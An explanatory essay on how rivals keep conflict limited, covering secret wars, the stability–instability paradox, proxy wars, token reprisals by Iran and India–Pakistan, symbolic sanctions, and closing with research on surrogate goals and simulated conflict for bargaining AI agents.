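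American officials soon learned that Soviet pilots were fighting in the Korean War. The CIA's *Russian pilots identified in Korean War* (1951) reported that American listeners had picked up urgent conversations in excellent Russian between fighter pilots and ground controllers. Winter-Levy's *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019) recounts that, within a year, intelligence agencies were writing of a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union. Neither the American nor the Soviet government told its people about the fighting. Paul Nitze, then head of policy planning at the State Department, later explained that the public would have demanded retaliation. The Korean War Educator website quotes him as adding, "we did not want war with the Soviets."

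Pilots did not always keep to the limits in the air. American pilots had orders not to attack the airfields that Soviet fighters used around Andong, on the Chinese bank of the Yalu. The corps complained in its report that by 1953 American "hunters" were forcing fights around those airfields. The Yalu still worked as a limit, probably because neither government publicly treated such incursions as an attack on China.

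### Why keep a rival's secret?

The political scientist Austin Carson built a theory around this silence, first in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and then in his book *Secret Wars* (2018). He argues that secrecy can help two enemies keep a war small. It hides provocations from people at home who would demand a stronger response. A government that fights but takes trouble to hide it also shows its rival that it cares about the outcome and does not want a wider war. This signal can work even after the press reports the fighting, because a government that still refuses to admit it is showing restraint.

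Carson tested the theory on foreign interventions in Spain in the 1930s, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), the political scientist John Schuessler reports that the theory correctly explained both the choice and the reasoning behind it in 12 of 16 interventions. The archives also contain direct evidence of motive. For example, German officials tracked secret Soviet activity in Spain and adjusted their own to avoid provoking the French and British public.

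Some of the secrecy can be explained in other ways. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* says Stalin probably thought he could keep the pilots' presence secret. If so, he was simply deceiving the Americans, although their later silence still fits Carson's theory. Dan Reiter, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that a government can hide only a fairly small force. China needed a huge army to rescue North Korea, so it intervened openly and called its soldiers volunteers.

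Schuessler's own objection is harder to answer. The great powers could accept losing these wars, and moderate stakes might explain both why they hid their role and why they did not escalate. He doubts that the United States and China would show the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. Nitze's explanation shows that officials kept quiet to avoid pressure for a wider war, but not that publicity would have caused one.

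### The stability–instability paradox

Schelling noticed that a government might refuse to discuss limits in advance, because an enemy that expected the limits to hold would be more willing to attack. In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder developed a similar worry into what scholars now call the stability–instability paradox. The more certain two nuclear powers are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer it is for either to start a smaller one.

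Suppose that seizing a strip of border land is worth 10 to a government, and a nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000. If an attack has a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss is 20, so the government does not attack. If a hotline and better-protected missiles cut that chance to half a percent, the expected loss falls to 5, so the government attacks. The safety measures have created a moral hazard by making the attack worthwhile, and the risk of nuclear war from this dispute has risen from zero to half a percent.

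Researchers have looked for the effect in records of threats, clashes and wars. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that when both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, they were much less likely to fight a war but took more risks in smaller disputes. But the study compared nuclear pairs with every other pair of states in the world. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) objects that a pair such as Tanzania and Turkey has little to fight about, so any pair of rivals will look aggressive by comparison.

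Bell and Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, accounted for earlier conflict between the states and found that two nuclear states were neither more nor less likely to fight each other, at any level of intensity. They contrast this with earlier results implying that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. A few dozen pairs are too few to support so precise a figure.

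Bailo and Goldsmith tried to estimate how much three pairs of rival states would have fought if they had not both had nuclear weapons. For each, they built an artificial pair by averaging other pairs of states, weighted so that the average resembled the rivals' record of conflict up to the year the second rival acquired the bomb. They then compared the real and artificial pairs in later years. India and Pakistan fought more than their artificial counterpart, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, although the data stop in 2010, only four years after the study's date for North Korea's bomb.

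The stability-instability paradox is the idea that nuclear weapons deter all-out war but can make limited war more likely. In a model by Robert Powell, the paradox mainly benefits a weaker state that cares more about the dispute. Pakistan fits that description in Kashmir. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the line of control near Kargil, and India fought to recover them without crossing the line.

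Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compared nuclear-armed states with one another and found that conventional war was far less likely when one side had an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. This is closer to Snyder's claim, which is about how stable the nuclear balance is, not just who has the bomb. The evidence is still thin. Of the 44 nuclear pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's data, 25 had no militarized conflict at all, and India and Pakistan account for much of the conflict among the rest. The paradox probably describes some rivalries, but it isn't a general law.

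### Who died

Estimates of the deaths in these wars vary enormously, partly because nobody counted civilians reliably.

| War | Deaths on all sides | American military deaths | Soviet military deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | 2–3 million | About 37,000 | About 300 |
| Vietnam, 1955–75 | 1–3.8 million | About 58,000 | Uncertain, probably few |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | 500,000–800,000 | Almost none | Dozens |
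| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | 600,000–2 million | Almost none | About 15,000 |

American and Soviet soldiers made up between 1 and 3 percent of the dead in these wars. Koreans, Vietnamese, Angolans and Afghans had their own reasons to fight, and some of the wars would have happened without foreign help, so the superpowers did not cause all the other deaths. But outsiders made at least some of the wars longer or more destructive, and the people who lived there had little say.

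A proxy war can leave two rivals better off and still be a disaster for the country where they fight it. Suppose that in a direct war each rival would lose 1,000 and a third country would lose 300. If the rivals stay out of the third country's civil war, its people lose 40 in that war, but there is a 5 percent chance that the rivals' quarrel leads to a direct war instead. If the rivals fight by proxy, there is no risk of direct war, but each rival loses 10 and the third country loses 100.

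| | Each rival's expected loss | Third country's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proxy war | 50 | 53 | 153 |
| Proxy war | 10 | 100 | 120 |

The total falls, and both rivals are much better off, but the third country loses nearly twice as much. If the chance of direct war was only 1 percent, the rivals gain nothing and the third country still loses. Whether proxy wars saved lives overall therefore depends on how likely a third world war would have been without them, which nobody knows. They may also have made such a war more likely by giving the superpowers more places to clash.

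### Do outside backers lengthen civil wars?

Outside help can give the weaker side a reason to fight on or give the stronger side enough to win, and the kind of help seems to matter. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017), in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, found that wars were less likely to end when rebels received money and guns from abroad. Rebels can use money for almost anything, so their enemy cannot easily tell how much stronger they have become. Such support adds to Fearon's problem of private information. Peace Science Digest's *External Support and Civil War Termination* reports that the same study found foreign troops lengthened wars when they helped the government and shortened them when they helped rebels.

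Paul Collier, Anke Hoeffler and Måns Söderbom found in 2004 that support for rebels alone shortened civil wars, according to *The Impact of External Support on Intrastate Conflict*. Other studies appear to disagree, perhaps partly because they classify support differently. A study that groups soldiers with cash could easily get a different result from one that separates them. Foreign governments may also choose to enter wars that were already hard to end, which would make their help look more harmful than it is.

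Cunningham (2010), in *Blocking Resolution*, argues that outside states prolong wars when they have aims of their own, because a peace deal then has to satisfy them too.

Fighting may stop when foreign backers leave, because the two sides must reconsider their chances. *Civil War Termination* (2013) models a government and rebels who keep fighting because each fears that the other would use a power-sharing deal to destroy it. In the model, a sudden change in foreign support is one of the few things that can end the war. In Angola, such a change brought peace only briefly. Cuban and South African troops went home as the Cold War ended, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in 1991. The rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected the election result the following year and went back to war, which he funded with diamonds. He kept fighting until government soldiers killed him in 2002.

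### Sponsors and proxies

A proxy can enlarge a dispute, which a champion in an English land case could not do, though he could cheat his employer. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, repeatedly asked Stalin for permission to invade the South before Stalin agreed in 1950. Three years later, when the Americans wanted a truce, South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, released about 27,000 prisoners of war to sabotage it. He tolerated an armistice only after the United States promised him a defense treaty and more aid, and he never signed it. In 1975 Cuba sent troops to Angola without first asking its sponsor, the Soviet Union.

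A sponsor can also end up fighting the war itself if its proxy is failing. The United States had fewer than 1,000 military advisers in South Vietnam in 1960 and more than 500,000 troops there in 1968. In 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan to save a communist government, and its forces soon killed that government's leader, whom Moscow no longer trusted. In both cases the sponsor had staked its reputation on the client, so withdrawing would have harmed the sponsor more than it would have at the start.

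Sponsors also change their aims. The United States at first armed Afghan rebels mainly to harass the Soviet army. According to the foreign-policy analyst Preble, President Reagan approved more advanced weapons and the more ambitious goal of Soviet withdrawal in March 1985. Pakistan's intelligence service distributed most of the arms and favored Islamist commanders, some of whom later fought each other for Kabul. According to the journalist Steve Coll's *Ghost Wars* (2004), the CIA supplied between 2,000 and 2,500 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. About 600 were still missing in 1996, after the Soviets had withdrawn, and the agency was trying to buy them back.

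### Is the war in Ukraine a proxy war?

From 2014, Russia armed and directed separatists in eastern Ukraine while denying that its own soldiers were there, which fits the definition of a proxy war well. People disagree about whether the term also applies to the war after February 2022, when Russia invaded openly and NATO members armed Ukraine.

People who call the war in Ukraine a proxy war point out that Ukraine depended heavily on Western weapons, money and intelligence, and that some Western leaders wanted more than Ukraine's survival. In April 2022 the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, said he wanted to see Russia weakened so that it could not repeat such an invasion. In March 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called it a proxy war between nuclear powers.

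The case against calling the war in Ukraine a proxy war is that Ukrainians were defending their own country from an invasion that NATO had not started, and would have fought without its help. They also made decisions their backers disliked, such as attacking Russian oil refineries in 2024 despite American objections. When the United States briefly stopped supplying weapons and intelligence in March 2025, Ukraine kept fighting. Russia was using its own army. The label describes an advantage some Western governments saw in the war, but it explains little about why either army was fighting.

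Russia's nuclear arsenal helped to keep NATO forces out of Ukraine, so the invasion can be read as an example of the stability–instability paradox. E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox* casts doubt on this reading, citing the theory's weak statistical support. The case also differs from a small war between two nuclear powers, because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons.

The limits on Western help to Ukraine are a good test of Schelling's ideas. Limits of degree kept moving. The United States and its allies at first withheld long-range rockets, modern tanks and F-16 fighters, then supplied them all. In May 2024 President Biden let Ukraine fire American weapons at targets just inside Russia, and in November he let it use longer-range missiles there. Russia responded by loosening its published conditions for using nuclear weapons and by firing a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead,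 at the city of Dnipro. It warned Washington about half an hour before the launch.

Limits of kind lasted much better than limits of degree. Through the end of 2025, no NATO government had openly sent troops into combat, Russia had not openly attacked the supply bases in Poland, and nobody had used a nuclear weapon. Schelling would have predicted roughly this, except that he feared a side which gave up a limit of degree would find nowhere else to stop. Each new kind of weapon brought threats but no war between Russia and NATO. Small steps may have been safer because no single one was dramatic enough to provoke a decisive response. They also gave Russia time to adapt to each weapon, and Ukrainians suffered as a result.

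Secrecy played a smaller part in the war in Ukraine than in Korea. The New York Times reported in 2025 that American officers helping Ukraine choose what to hit had called Russian positions "points of interest" instead of targets, a distinction similar to those Carson describes. But when North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight for Russia in late 2024, the governments of Ukraine, South Korea and the United States announced it within weeks. Russia and North Korea admitted it only the following April. American officials linked the decision on longer-range missiles partly to these troops' arrival, so in this case exposure and escalation occurred together.

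The losses again fell very unevenly. In June 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated that up to 250,000 Russian soldiers and between 60,000 and 100,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died. The war had stayed limited for NATO, but in Ukraine it had long been the largest in Europe since 1945.

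## Symbolic retaliation and sanctions between states

In a token reprisal, a government that has been attacked strikes back just hard enough to say that it has responded, and hopes the exchange ends there. Unlike a limited war, the reprisal is not a fight over the disputed prize and does not change who holds it.

A symbolic reprisal has to satisfy people at home who expect a response, and it should remind the rival that worse is possible. But it must do so little harm that the rival prefers to stop. Suppose people rate reprisals from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (an all-out attack). The government's own public will accept anything above 3, and the rival's public will demand an answer to anything above 5. A reprisal of 4 then ends the exchange. If the rival's public will tolerate nothing above 2, no reprisal satisfies both publics.

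The publics of two states in a dispute rarely hear the same account of a reprisal. If the government that retaliated can tell its people that it did serious damage, while the government that was hit can tell its people that it suffered little, both can stop. It therefore helps when the damage is uncertain, and when the governments don't challenge each other's exaggerations.

### Expelling diplomats

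In the mildest reprisals, governments expel each other's diplomats, often in equal numbers. The Vienna Convention of 1961 lets them do so without giving a reason. In March 2018 Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats after a nerve agent attack on the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, and Russia expelled 23 British diplomats in return. The United States then expelled 60 Russians and closed the Russian consulate in Seattle, and Russia responded by expelling 60 Americans and closing the American consulate in St. Petersburg.

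A state's reply to an expulsion need not match it exactly or come at once. When Britain expelled or barred 105 Soviet officials in 1971, Moscow did the same to only 18 Britons. Russia did not retaliate at first when President Obama expelled 35 of its diplomats in December 2016. Seven months later, as Congress passed new sanctions, President Putin ordered the American mission to cut 755 posts, which he said would leave the two countries with equal numbers of staff.

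Both governments can count the diplomats expelled, and each knows roughly what reply to expect. But expulsions are weak evidence that symbolic retaliation prevents wars, because Britain was never going to attack Russia over the poisoning.

### Al Asad, January 2020

On January 3, 2020, an American drone strike near Baghdad airport killed General Qassem Soleimani, who ran the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's foreign operations. Iran's leaders promised severe revenge. President Trump threatened to hit 52 Iranian sites if Iran attacked Americans.

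Five days later Iran fired 16 ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and 11 landed on the Al Asad air base. Iran had told Iraq's prime minister shortly beforehand that its response was about to begin. American intelligence had seen the attack coming hours earlier, so most of the troops had left or taken shelter, and nobody died.

Iranian state television reported 80 American deaths, and Iran's foreign minister said its response was proportionate and finished. Trump responded with more sanctions, announcing the next morning that no Americans had been harmed and that Iran appeared to be standing down.

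Trump's statement about injuries was wrong. Over the next month, the Pentagon raised its count of service members with traumatic brain injuries from zero to 109. Trump at first dismissed their symptoms as headaches. The crisis had passed by the time Americans learned how many troops the missiles had hurt.

The Iranian attack left a good deal to luck, although UnHerd (2025) describes it as tightly choreographed. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, later said that he might have lost 100 to 150 people without the evacuation. With losses that high, the attack would hardly have seemed symbolic.

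A few hours after the attack, a Revolutionary Guard air defense crew on alert for an American counterattack shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board, most of them Iranians or Canadians. Iran had not closed its airspace, and it denied responsibility for three days.

### Al Udeid, June 2025

Iran used much the same method in 2025, with more warning and less damage. Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, and the United States joined in on June 22, dropping 14 very large bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. The next day Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, the forward headquarters of the US military's Central Command. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that the number of missiles matched the number of bombs, and thought Iran wanted to restore deterrence without further escalation.

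Iran notified Qatar beforehand. The Americans had already moved their aircraft out, and Qatar closed its airspace. Trump gave a more colorful version at a rally in July, saying the Iranians had asked him for 14 shots and he told them to go ahead (TRT World, 2025).

Trump called Iran's attack on the air base in Qatar "very weak," thanked Iran for the notice and said that air defenses had stopped 13 missiles and let the last one go because it posed no threat. But satellite images showed that a missile had destroyed a dome housing $15 million worth of communications equipment, as Gambrell (2025) reported in *Pentagon acknowledges Iran's attack on Qatar air base hit dome*. On July 11, hours after the report came out, the Pentagon admitted the hit. Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that the missiles had "smashed" the base.

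So each government described a different attack to its own people, and neither had to accept the other's account. The reprisal worked about as well as anyone could have hoped as a way to end an exchange of fire, since Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran within hours.

### Why restraint did not prevent the war of 2026

The peace lasted eight months. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

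One explanation is that Iran's token replies made war look low-risk. *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026), an account of the White House meetings, reports that Trump seemed to expect a very quick war, and that Iran's "tepid response" in June 2025 had reinforced this impression. In *A month before Iran strikes, Trump told Iranian protesters help was on* (Madhani and Boak, 2026), the former diplomat Aaron David Miller similarly points out that Trump had left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, killed Soleimani in 2020 and bombed the nuclear sites in 2025, all with few consequences for himself. The News, summarizing a TIME story, reports that the administration expected limited retaliation because of past experience.

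Observers can reasonably take a token reply as a sign of weakness, because a state that is holding back may respond in the same way as one that can do no more. Suppose an observer thinks Iran is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong Iran would choose a token reply three times in four, and a weak one always would. After one token reply, the observer's estimate that Iran is strong falls from 50 to 43 percent. After three, it falls to 30 percent, even if Iran has been strong throughout.

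Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that this is roughly what happened. Iran had more capacity than it used in 2024 and 2025, and its limited attacks let it study how American and Israeli missile defenses responded. That reading benefits from hindsight, and there was much other evidence about Iran's strength besides the token replies. Iran had fired some 500 missiles at Israel in June 2025. General Dan Caine, Trump's top military adviser, warned before the war that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, but Trump assumed that Iran would give in first.

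The other explanations concern why Trump wanted a war at all:

- Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that waiting would make an attack more costly, because Iran was building missiles and protecting its nuclear program. This is the commitment problem of a rival that is growing stronger, and no token reprisal can solve it.
- Trump said that he had realized the Iranians would never agree to his terms. His negotiators told him that a deal was probably possible but would take months.
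- American forces had captured Venezuela's president in January without losing anyone. CEBRI's *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* holds that this success, together with the muted reply at Al Udeid, fed the White House's confidence.
- Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, blames a security dilemma, in which Iran's attempts to protect itself looked like aggression to Washington.

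New intelligence that Khamenei would meet other leaders above ground then decided the timing. These explanations are largely compatible. The quarrel over missiles and uranium gave Trump a reason to attack, and Iran's earlier restraint probably lowered his estimate of the risk. A harsher Iranian reply in June 2025 might have prevented the war, but it could just as easily have started one eight months sooner.

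Symbolic retaliation may also encourage a later war by making the retaliating state look weak. Trump could stop in 2025 because he could tell Americans that Iran's attack had been feeble, but he then seems to have planned a war partly because he believed the attack really was feeble.

According to an article in Iran Daily, a government newspaper, Tehran concluded that restraint does not deter unless the other side returns it. Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion* dates the change earlier, to the months before the June 2025 war, when Iran's warnings became less consistent. On the first day of the 2026 war, Iran attacked all six Arab Gulf states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and it later restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran still often answered in kind, but this did not keep the attacks small. CSIS's *Visualizing Iran’s Escalation Strategy* describes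 Iran hitting infrastructure after attacks on its own, and aiming at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona after an attack on Natanz.

The two countries signed a memorandum in June. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in December that talks had stalled and the countries were still exchanging strikes, but at a lower intensity than in the war's first weeks.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have gone through three rounds of retaliation since 2016. Each began with an attack in Indian-controlled Kashmir that India blamed on militants backed by Pakistan.

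| Year | Attack | India's reprisal | Pakistan's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Gunmen killed 19 soldiers at Uri | Commandos raided just across the line of control | Denied that the raid had taken place |
| 2019 | A suicide bomber killed 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama | Jets bombed a site near Balakot, outside Kashmir | Jets struck open ground near Indian military sites and shot down a fighter |
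| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam | Missiles and bombs hit nine sites, some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province | Shot down Indian jets, then attacked bases with drones and missiles |

In 2016 Pakistan denied that an Indian raid had taken place, which was an efficient way to avoid further fighting. Nobody could blame the Pakistani army for failing to answer a raid that, officially, had not happened. India's government could still celebrate the raid at home.

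In 2019 India and Pakistan again gave incompatible accounts. India said it had killed many militants near Balakot, though reporters and satellite images found little damage. Pakistan said it had deliberately aimed its own strikes at empty ground. It also captured an Indian fighter pilot and sent him home two days later. Each government could claim to have done better than the other.

In May 2025 India called its first strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory," but Pakistan did not treat them that way. Over four days the fighting spread to air bases deep inside both countries, including one near Pakistan's army headquarters, and killed dozens of people before a ceasefire on May 10. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India had only paused its operation, and his government said it would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war.

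Each round may have reached further than the last because repeating an earlier reprisal can look weak to voters, so a leader who wants credit for a strong response has to go beyond it. The earlier rounds had also ended without disaster, which could make the next step seem safe. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations from simpler ones, such as better drones and missiles, or the particular anger over the murder of 26 civilians. But they do show that a token reprisal that stops one crisis can become the starting point for the next.

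### Shooting down drones

Governments can also keep a clash small if the target has nobody in it. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested whether the lack of a crew affects how people respond to the loss of an aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that they had lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a similar plane and its crew of four.

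All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended air strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft Katunia had shot down, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group was 1 in 35. Two of the crewed-aircraft teams also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. The drone teams joked about their loss, and one officer concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they worried that Katunia would take silence as permission, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force.

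Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had survived.

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth about $130 million near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American plane nearby. Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, saying they would have killed about 150 people and been out of proportion to the loss of a machine. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

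This fits Lin-Greenberg's theory less well than it seems to. Senior military advisers had focused on a plan to strike three sites in Iran (Mascaro and Riechmann 2019), and a different president might have approved it. None of the drone teams in the wargames would have carried out such a strike.

The theory also concerns attacks on drones, but an attack by a drone, such as the one that killed Soleimani, can be as provocative as any other.

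If losing a drone matters less, governments may send more of them into dangerous places, and rivals may shoot more of them down. Lin-Greenberg accepts both points. In an earlier talk, *Game of Drones*, he argued that drones make conflicts more frequent but less intense, and a further wargame suggested that leaders are more willing to fire at a drone. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that he calls this a moral hazard.

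As with safer duels, the benefit disappears if the number of incidents rises faster than the danger of each one falls, and nobody has measured either change for drones. Repeated losses could also change how a country responds, as Lin-Greenberg notes, especially if it has few drones to spare.

### Sanctions as a gesture

Economic sanctions let a government punish a rival without using military force. Researchers call a sanction instrumental, or coercive, if it aims to change the target's behavior, and symbolic if it mainly aims to show disapproval. The sociologist Johan Galtung drew this distinction in 1967. He wrote that sanctions can at least express a moral position when military action is impossible and doing nothing would look like complicity.

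The same embargo can both coerce its target and win leaders credit at home, so researchers look for signs of what a government wanted from it. Walentek (2019) compares these two motives when several states impose sanctions together. If the states want to coerce the target, each has to worry that the others will keep trading with it. If leaders mainly want credit at home, it hardly matters to them whether the sanctions work.

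Whang, in *Playing to the Home Crowd*, sets out the leader's calculation. Let P be the chance that the sanctions succeed, B the benefit if they do, C the cost of failure, A the approval gained from acting and K the cost of imposing them. Their value to the leader is

PB − (1 − P)C + A − K.

Even when P is zero, imposing sanctions is worthwhile if A is greater than C + K, which depends on whether voters reward the gesture.

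Whang tested whether imposing sanctions raises a president's approval, using 624 months of American ratings from 1948 to 1999, a period in which the United States imposed 168 sanctions. In a model where presidents respond to past ratings, new sanctions raised approval by about 1.2 percentage points the next month. In a model where they anticipate future ratings, the gain was 3.3 points. Starting a more serious foreign crisis raised approval by about 4 points.

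The gap between Whang's two estimates shows how much the result depends on the model. *Using economic sanctions does not boost a president's approval rating, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) describes later work by Clayton Webb, who found that sanctions imposed between 1978 and 2005 moderately reduced approval on average rather than raising it. Webb suggests that voters worry about the economic effects at home. Presidents may still believe that sanctions will help them, or fear that doing nothing would hurt them more, but it is far from established that sanctions make them more popular.

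Symbolic sanctions are also weak evidence that a government could do more damage. In a study summarized by Poliscidata, Whang and Hannah June Kim found that targets rarely changed their view of a government's resolve after it imposed sanctions, and did so much more often after a military challenge. A government that is bluffing can still impose sanctions, whereas firing a missile at an almost empty base at least shows that the missile works.

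Sanctions come closest to replacing force when a government has a military plan ready and does not use it. Trump, for example, answered Iran's attack on Al Asad with sanctions after publicly threatening to strike 52 targets. Russia's sanctions on Turkey in 2015 replaced force only in part. Russia banned Turkish fruit and charter holidays and did not attack Turkey, but it bombed Turkey's allies in Syria. Many other sanctions do not replace force. The United States was not going to invade the Soviet Union in 1980, when President Carter cut off grain sales over the war in Afghanistan.

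Sanctions can also accompany force or come before it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments imposed sanctions while sending weapons. The United Nations put an embargo on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Some American senators wanted to give the embargo a year or more to work, but the United States and its allies began bombing after five months. The embargo outlasted that war by twelve years, and ordinary Iraqis suffered far more from it than Saddam Hussein did.

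## Surrogate goals and simulated conflict for AI agents, 2016 to 2026

A token reprisal ends a crisis only if the rival accepts it as enough, and nobody can be sure of that beforehand. Researchers who worry about conflict between AI systems want to settle this in advance by building the substitute for fighting into the agents that will bargain. They have two main designs.

A surrogate goal redirects threats toward a harmless outcome. The agent's owner picks an outcome that doesn't harm the owner, such as a rival burning its own money, and makes the agent respond to threats of it exactly as it would to threats of real harm. Simulated conflict is used only after talks fail. The agents make the same demands as they otherwise would, but commit in advance to honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Neither design requires anyone to bargain more generously or agree on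 what is fair.

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the following year. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman called Alice who wants money but cares more about staying alive, so an extortionist could threaten to kill her. She gives herself a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. The extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

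### A threat with the prices filled in

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example from business in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob's AI agent decides how to respond, and Bob has told it to treat burning $100 as seriously as spending $100 on negative ads.

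Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and bring Alice $300, the ads would cost him $500, and Alice carries out her threat whenever the agent refuses. The average results are as follows.

| Alice's threat | How often the agent gives in | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 of negative ads | 70% | −$360 | +$180 |
| Burning $100 | 70% | −$210 | +$180 |
| Burning $100 | 20% | −$60 | −$20 |

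When the surrogate goal works properly (middle row), Bob loses the market as often as before but saves the $150 that the ads would have cost him on average. Alice does as well as before.

Because Alice does as well either way, she has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money. Bob can give her one by making the harmless threat slightly cheaper to carry out. If his agent treats $95 burned like $100 of ads, Alice's average rises to $181.50. Bob could instead make the agent a little less willing to give in over ads, but that could hurt him if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal and threatens ads anyway.

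The discount may have to be much larger if Alice knows things that Bob does not. For example, she might own a newspaper and get the ads almost free. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann argues that a bigger discount deflects more threats but also weakens Bob's bargaining position.

### Improvements that need no forecast

Oesterheld and Conitzer turned the idea into a general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021; journal version 2022). In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert, and each government lets a commission of experts decide whether to send its army to claim it. If only one country sends its army, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If both do, they fight and each gets −3.

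The governments cannot predict what the commissions will do, but they can tell the commissions to leave the armies at home, send only the country's leader to make a claim, and treat a clash between two leaders as if it were the war, at −3 each. The commissions then face the same choices with the same numbers as before, so they should decide the same way. If both claim the desert, no war follows, and each government actually gets 1. Each government must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because a country without an army would get −5 against a rival that kept its own.

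This is a safe Pareto improvement. For instance, if each commission would have claimed the desert one time in four, war would have broken out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each government's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The governments need only believe that the commissions will play two games with the same structure in the same way, and will ignore any option that is always worse than another. They don't have to know the odds of each claim or agree on them.

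Simulated conflict has a similar advantage. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 20 in a war. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 90 percent and B puts its own at 60 percent. A then expects to gain 70 from war and B expects to gain 40, which add up to more than the prize, so no division of it satisfies both. A lottery with fixed odds fails for the same reason. But if both trust a simulation to be accurate, each expects the same chance of winning it as of winning the war, without the loss of 20. They can therefore agree to the simulation even though at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

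DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study whether each party would choose to take part in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, which models the parties as computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the defaults clash and both programs allow renegotiation, the programs look for an outcome that is better for both and play that instead. The researchers prove that a party has nothing to lose by allowing renegotiation, provided it is certain that others will not punish it for doing so.

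They also prove, under similar assumptions, that each party can secure at least what it would get from the worst deal that wastes nothing. This is reassuring about doomsday weapons but offers little reassurance about ordinary wars. In the prize example, B's worst such deal is to hand over everything, which B likes less than fighting. The proof may also need repair, because the Center on Long-Term Risk says in its 2026 research agenda that one of the algorithms offers a fallback unconditionally and is therefore open to exploitation.

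*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extended the theory of token games. In a token game, players first commit to turning the outcome of a symbolic game into real actions and payments, then choose their moves in that game.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They drafted 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario also came with a threat to burn the same amount of money and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

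The model had to give in or refuse. The researchers sampled 20 answers for each version to estimate how often it gave in, then compared its response to burning money with its original response to the ordinary threat. They tried four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which the right answer to a threat to burn money was the answer to the matching ordinary threat.
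- A three-step method used separate prompts. One asked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, another translated it into the ordinary threat, and a third asked for a response to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to translate.

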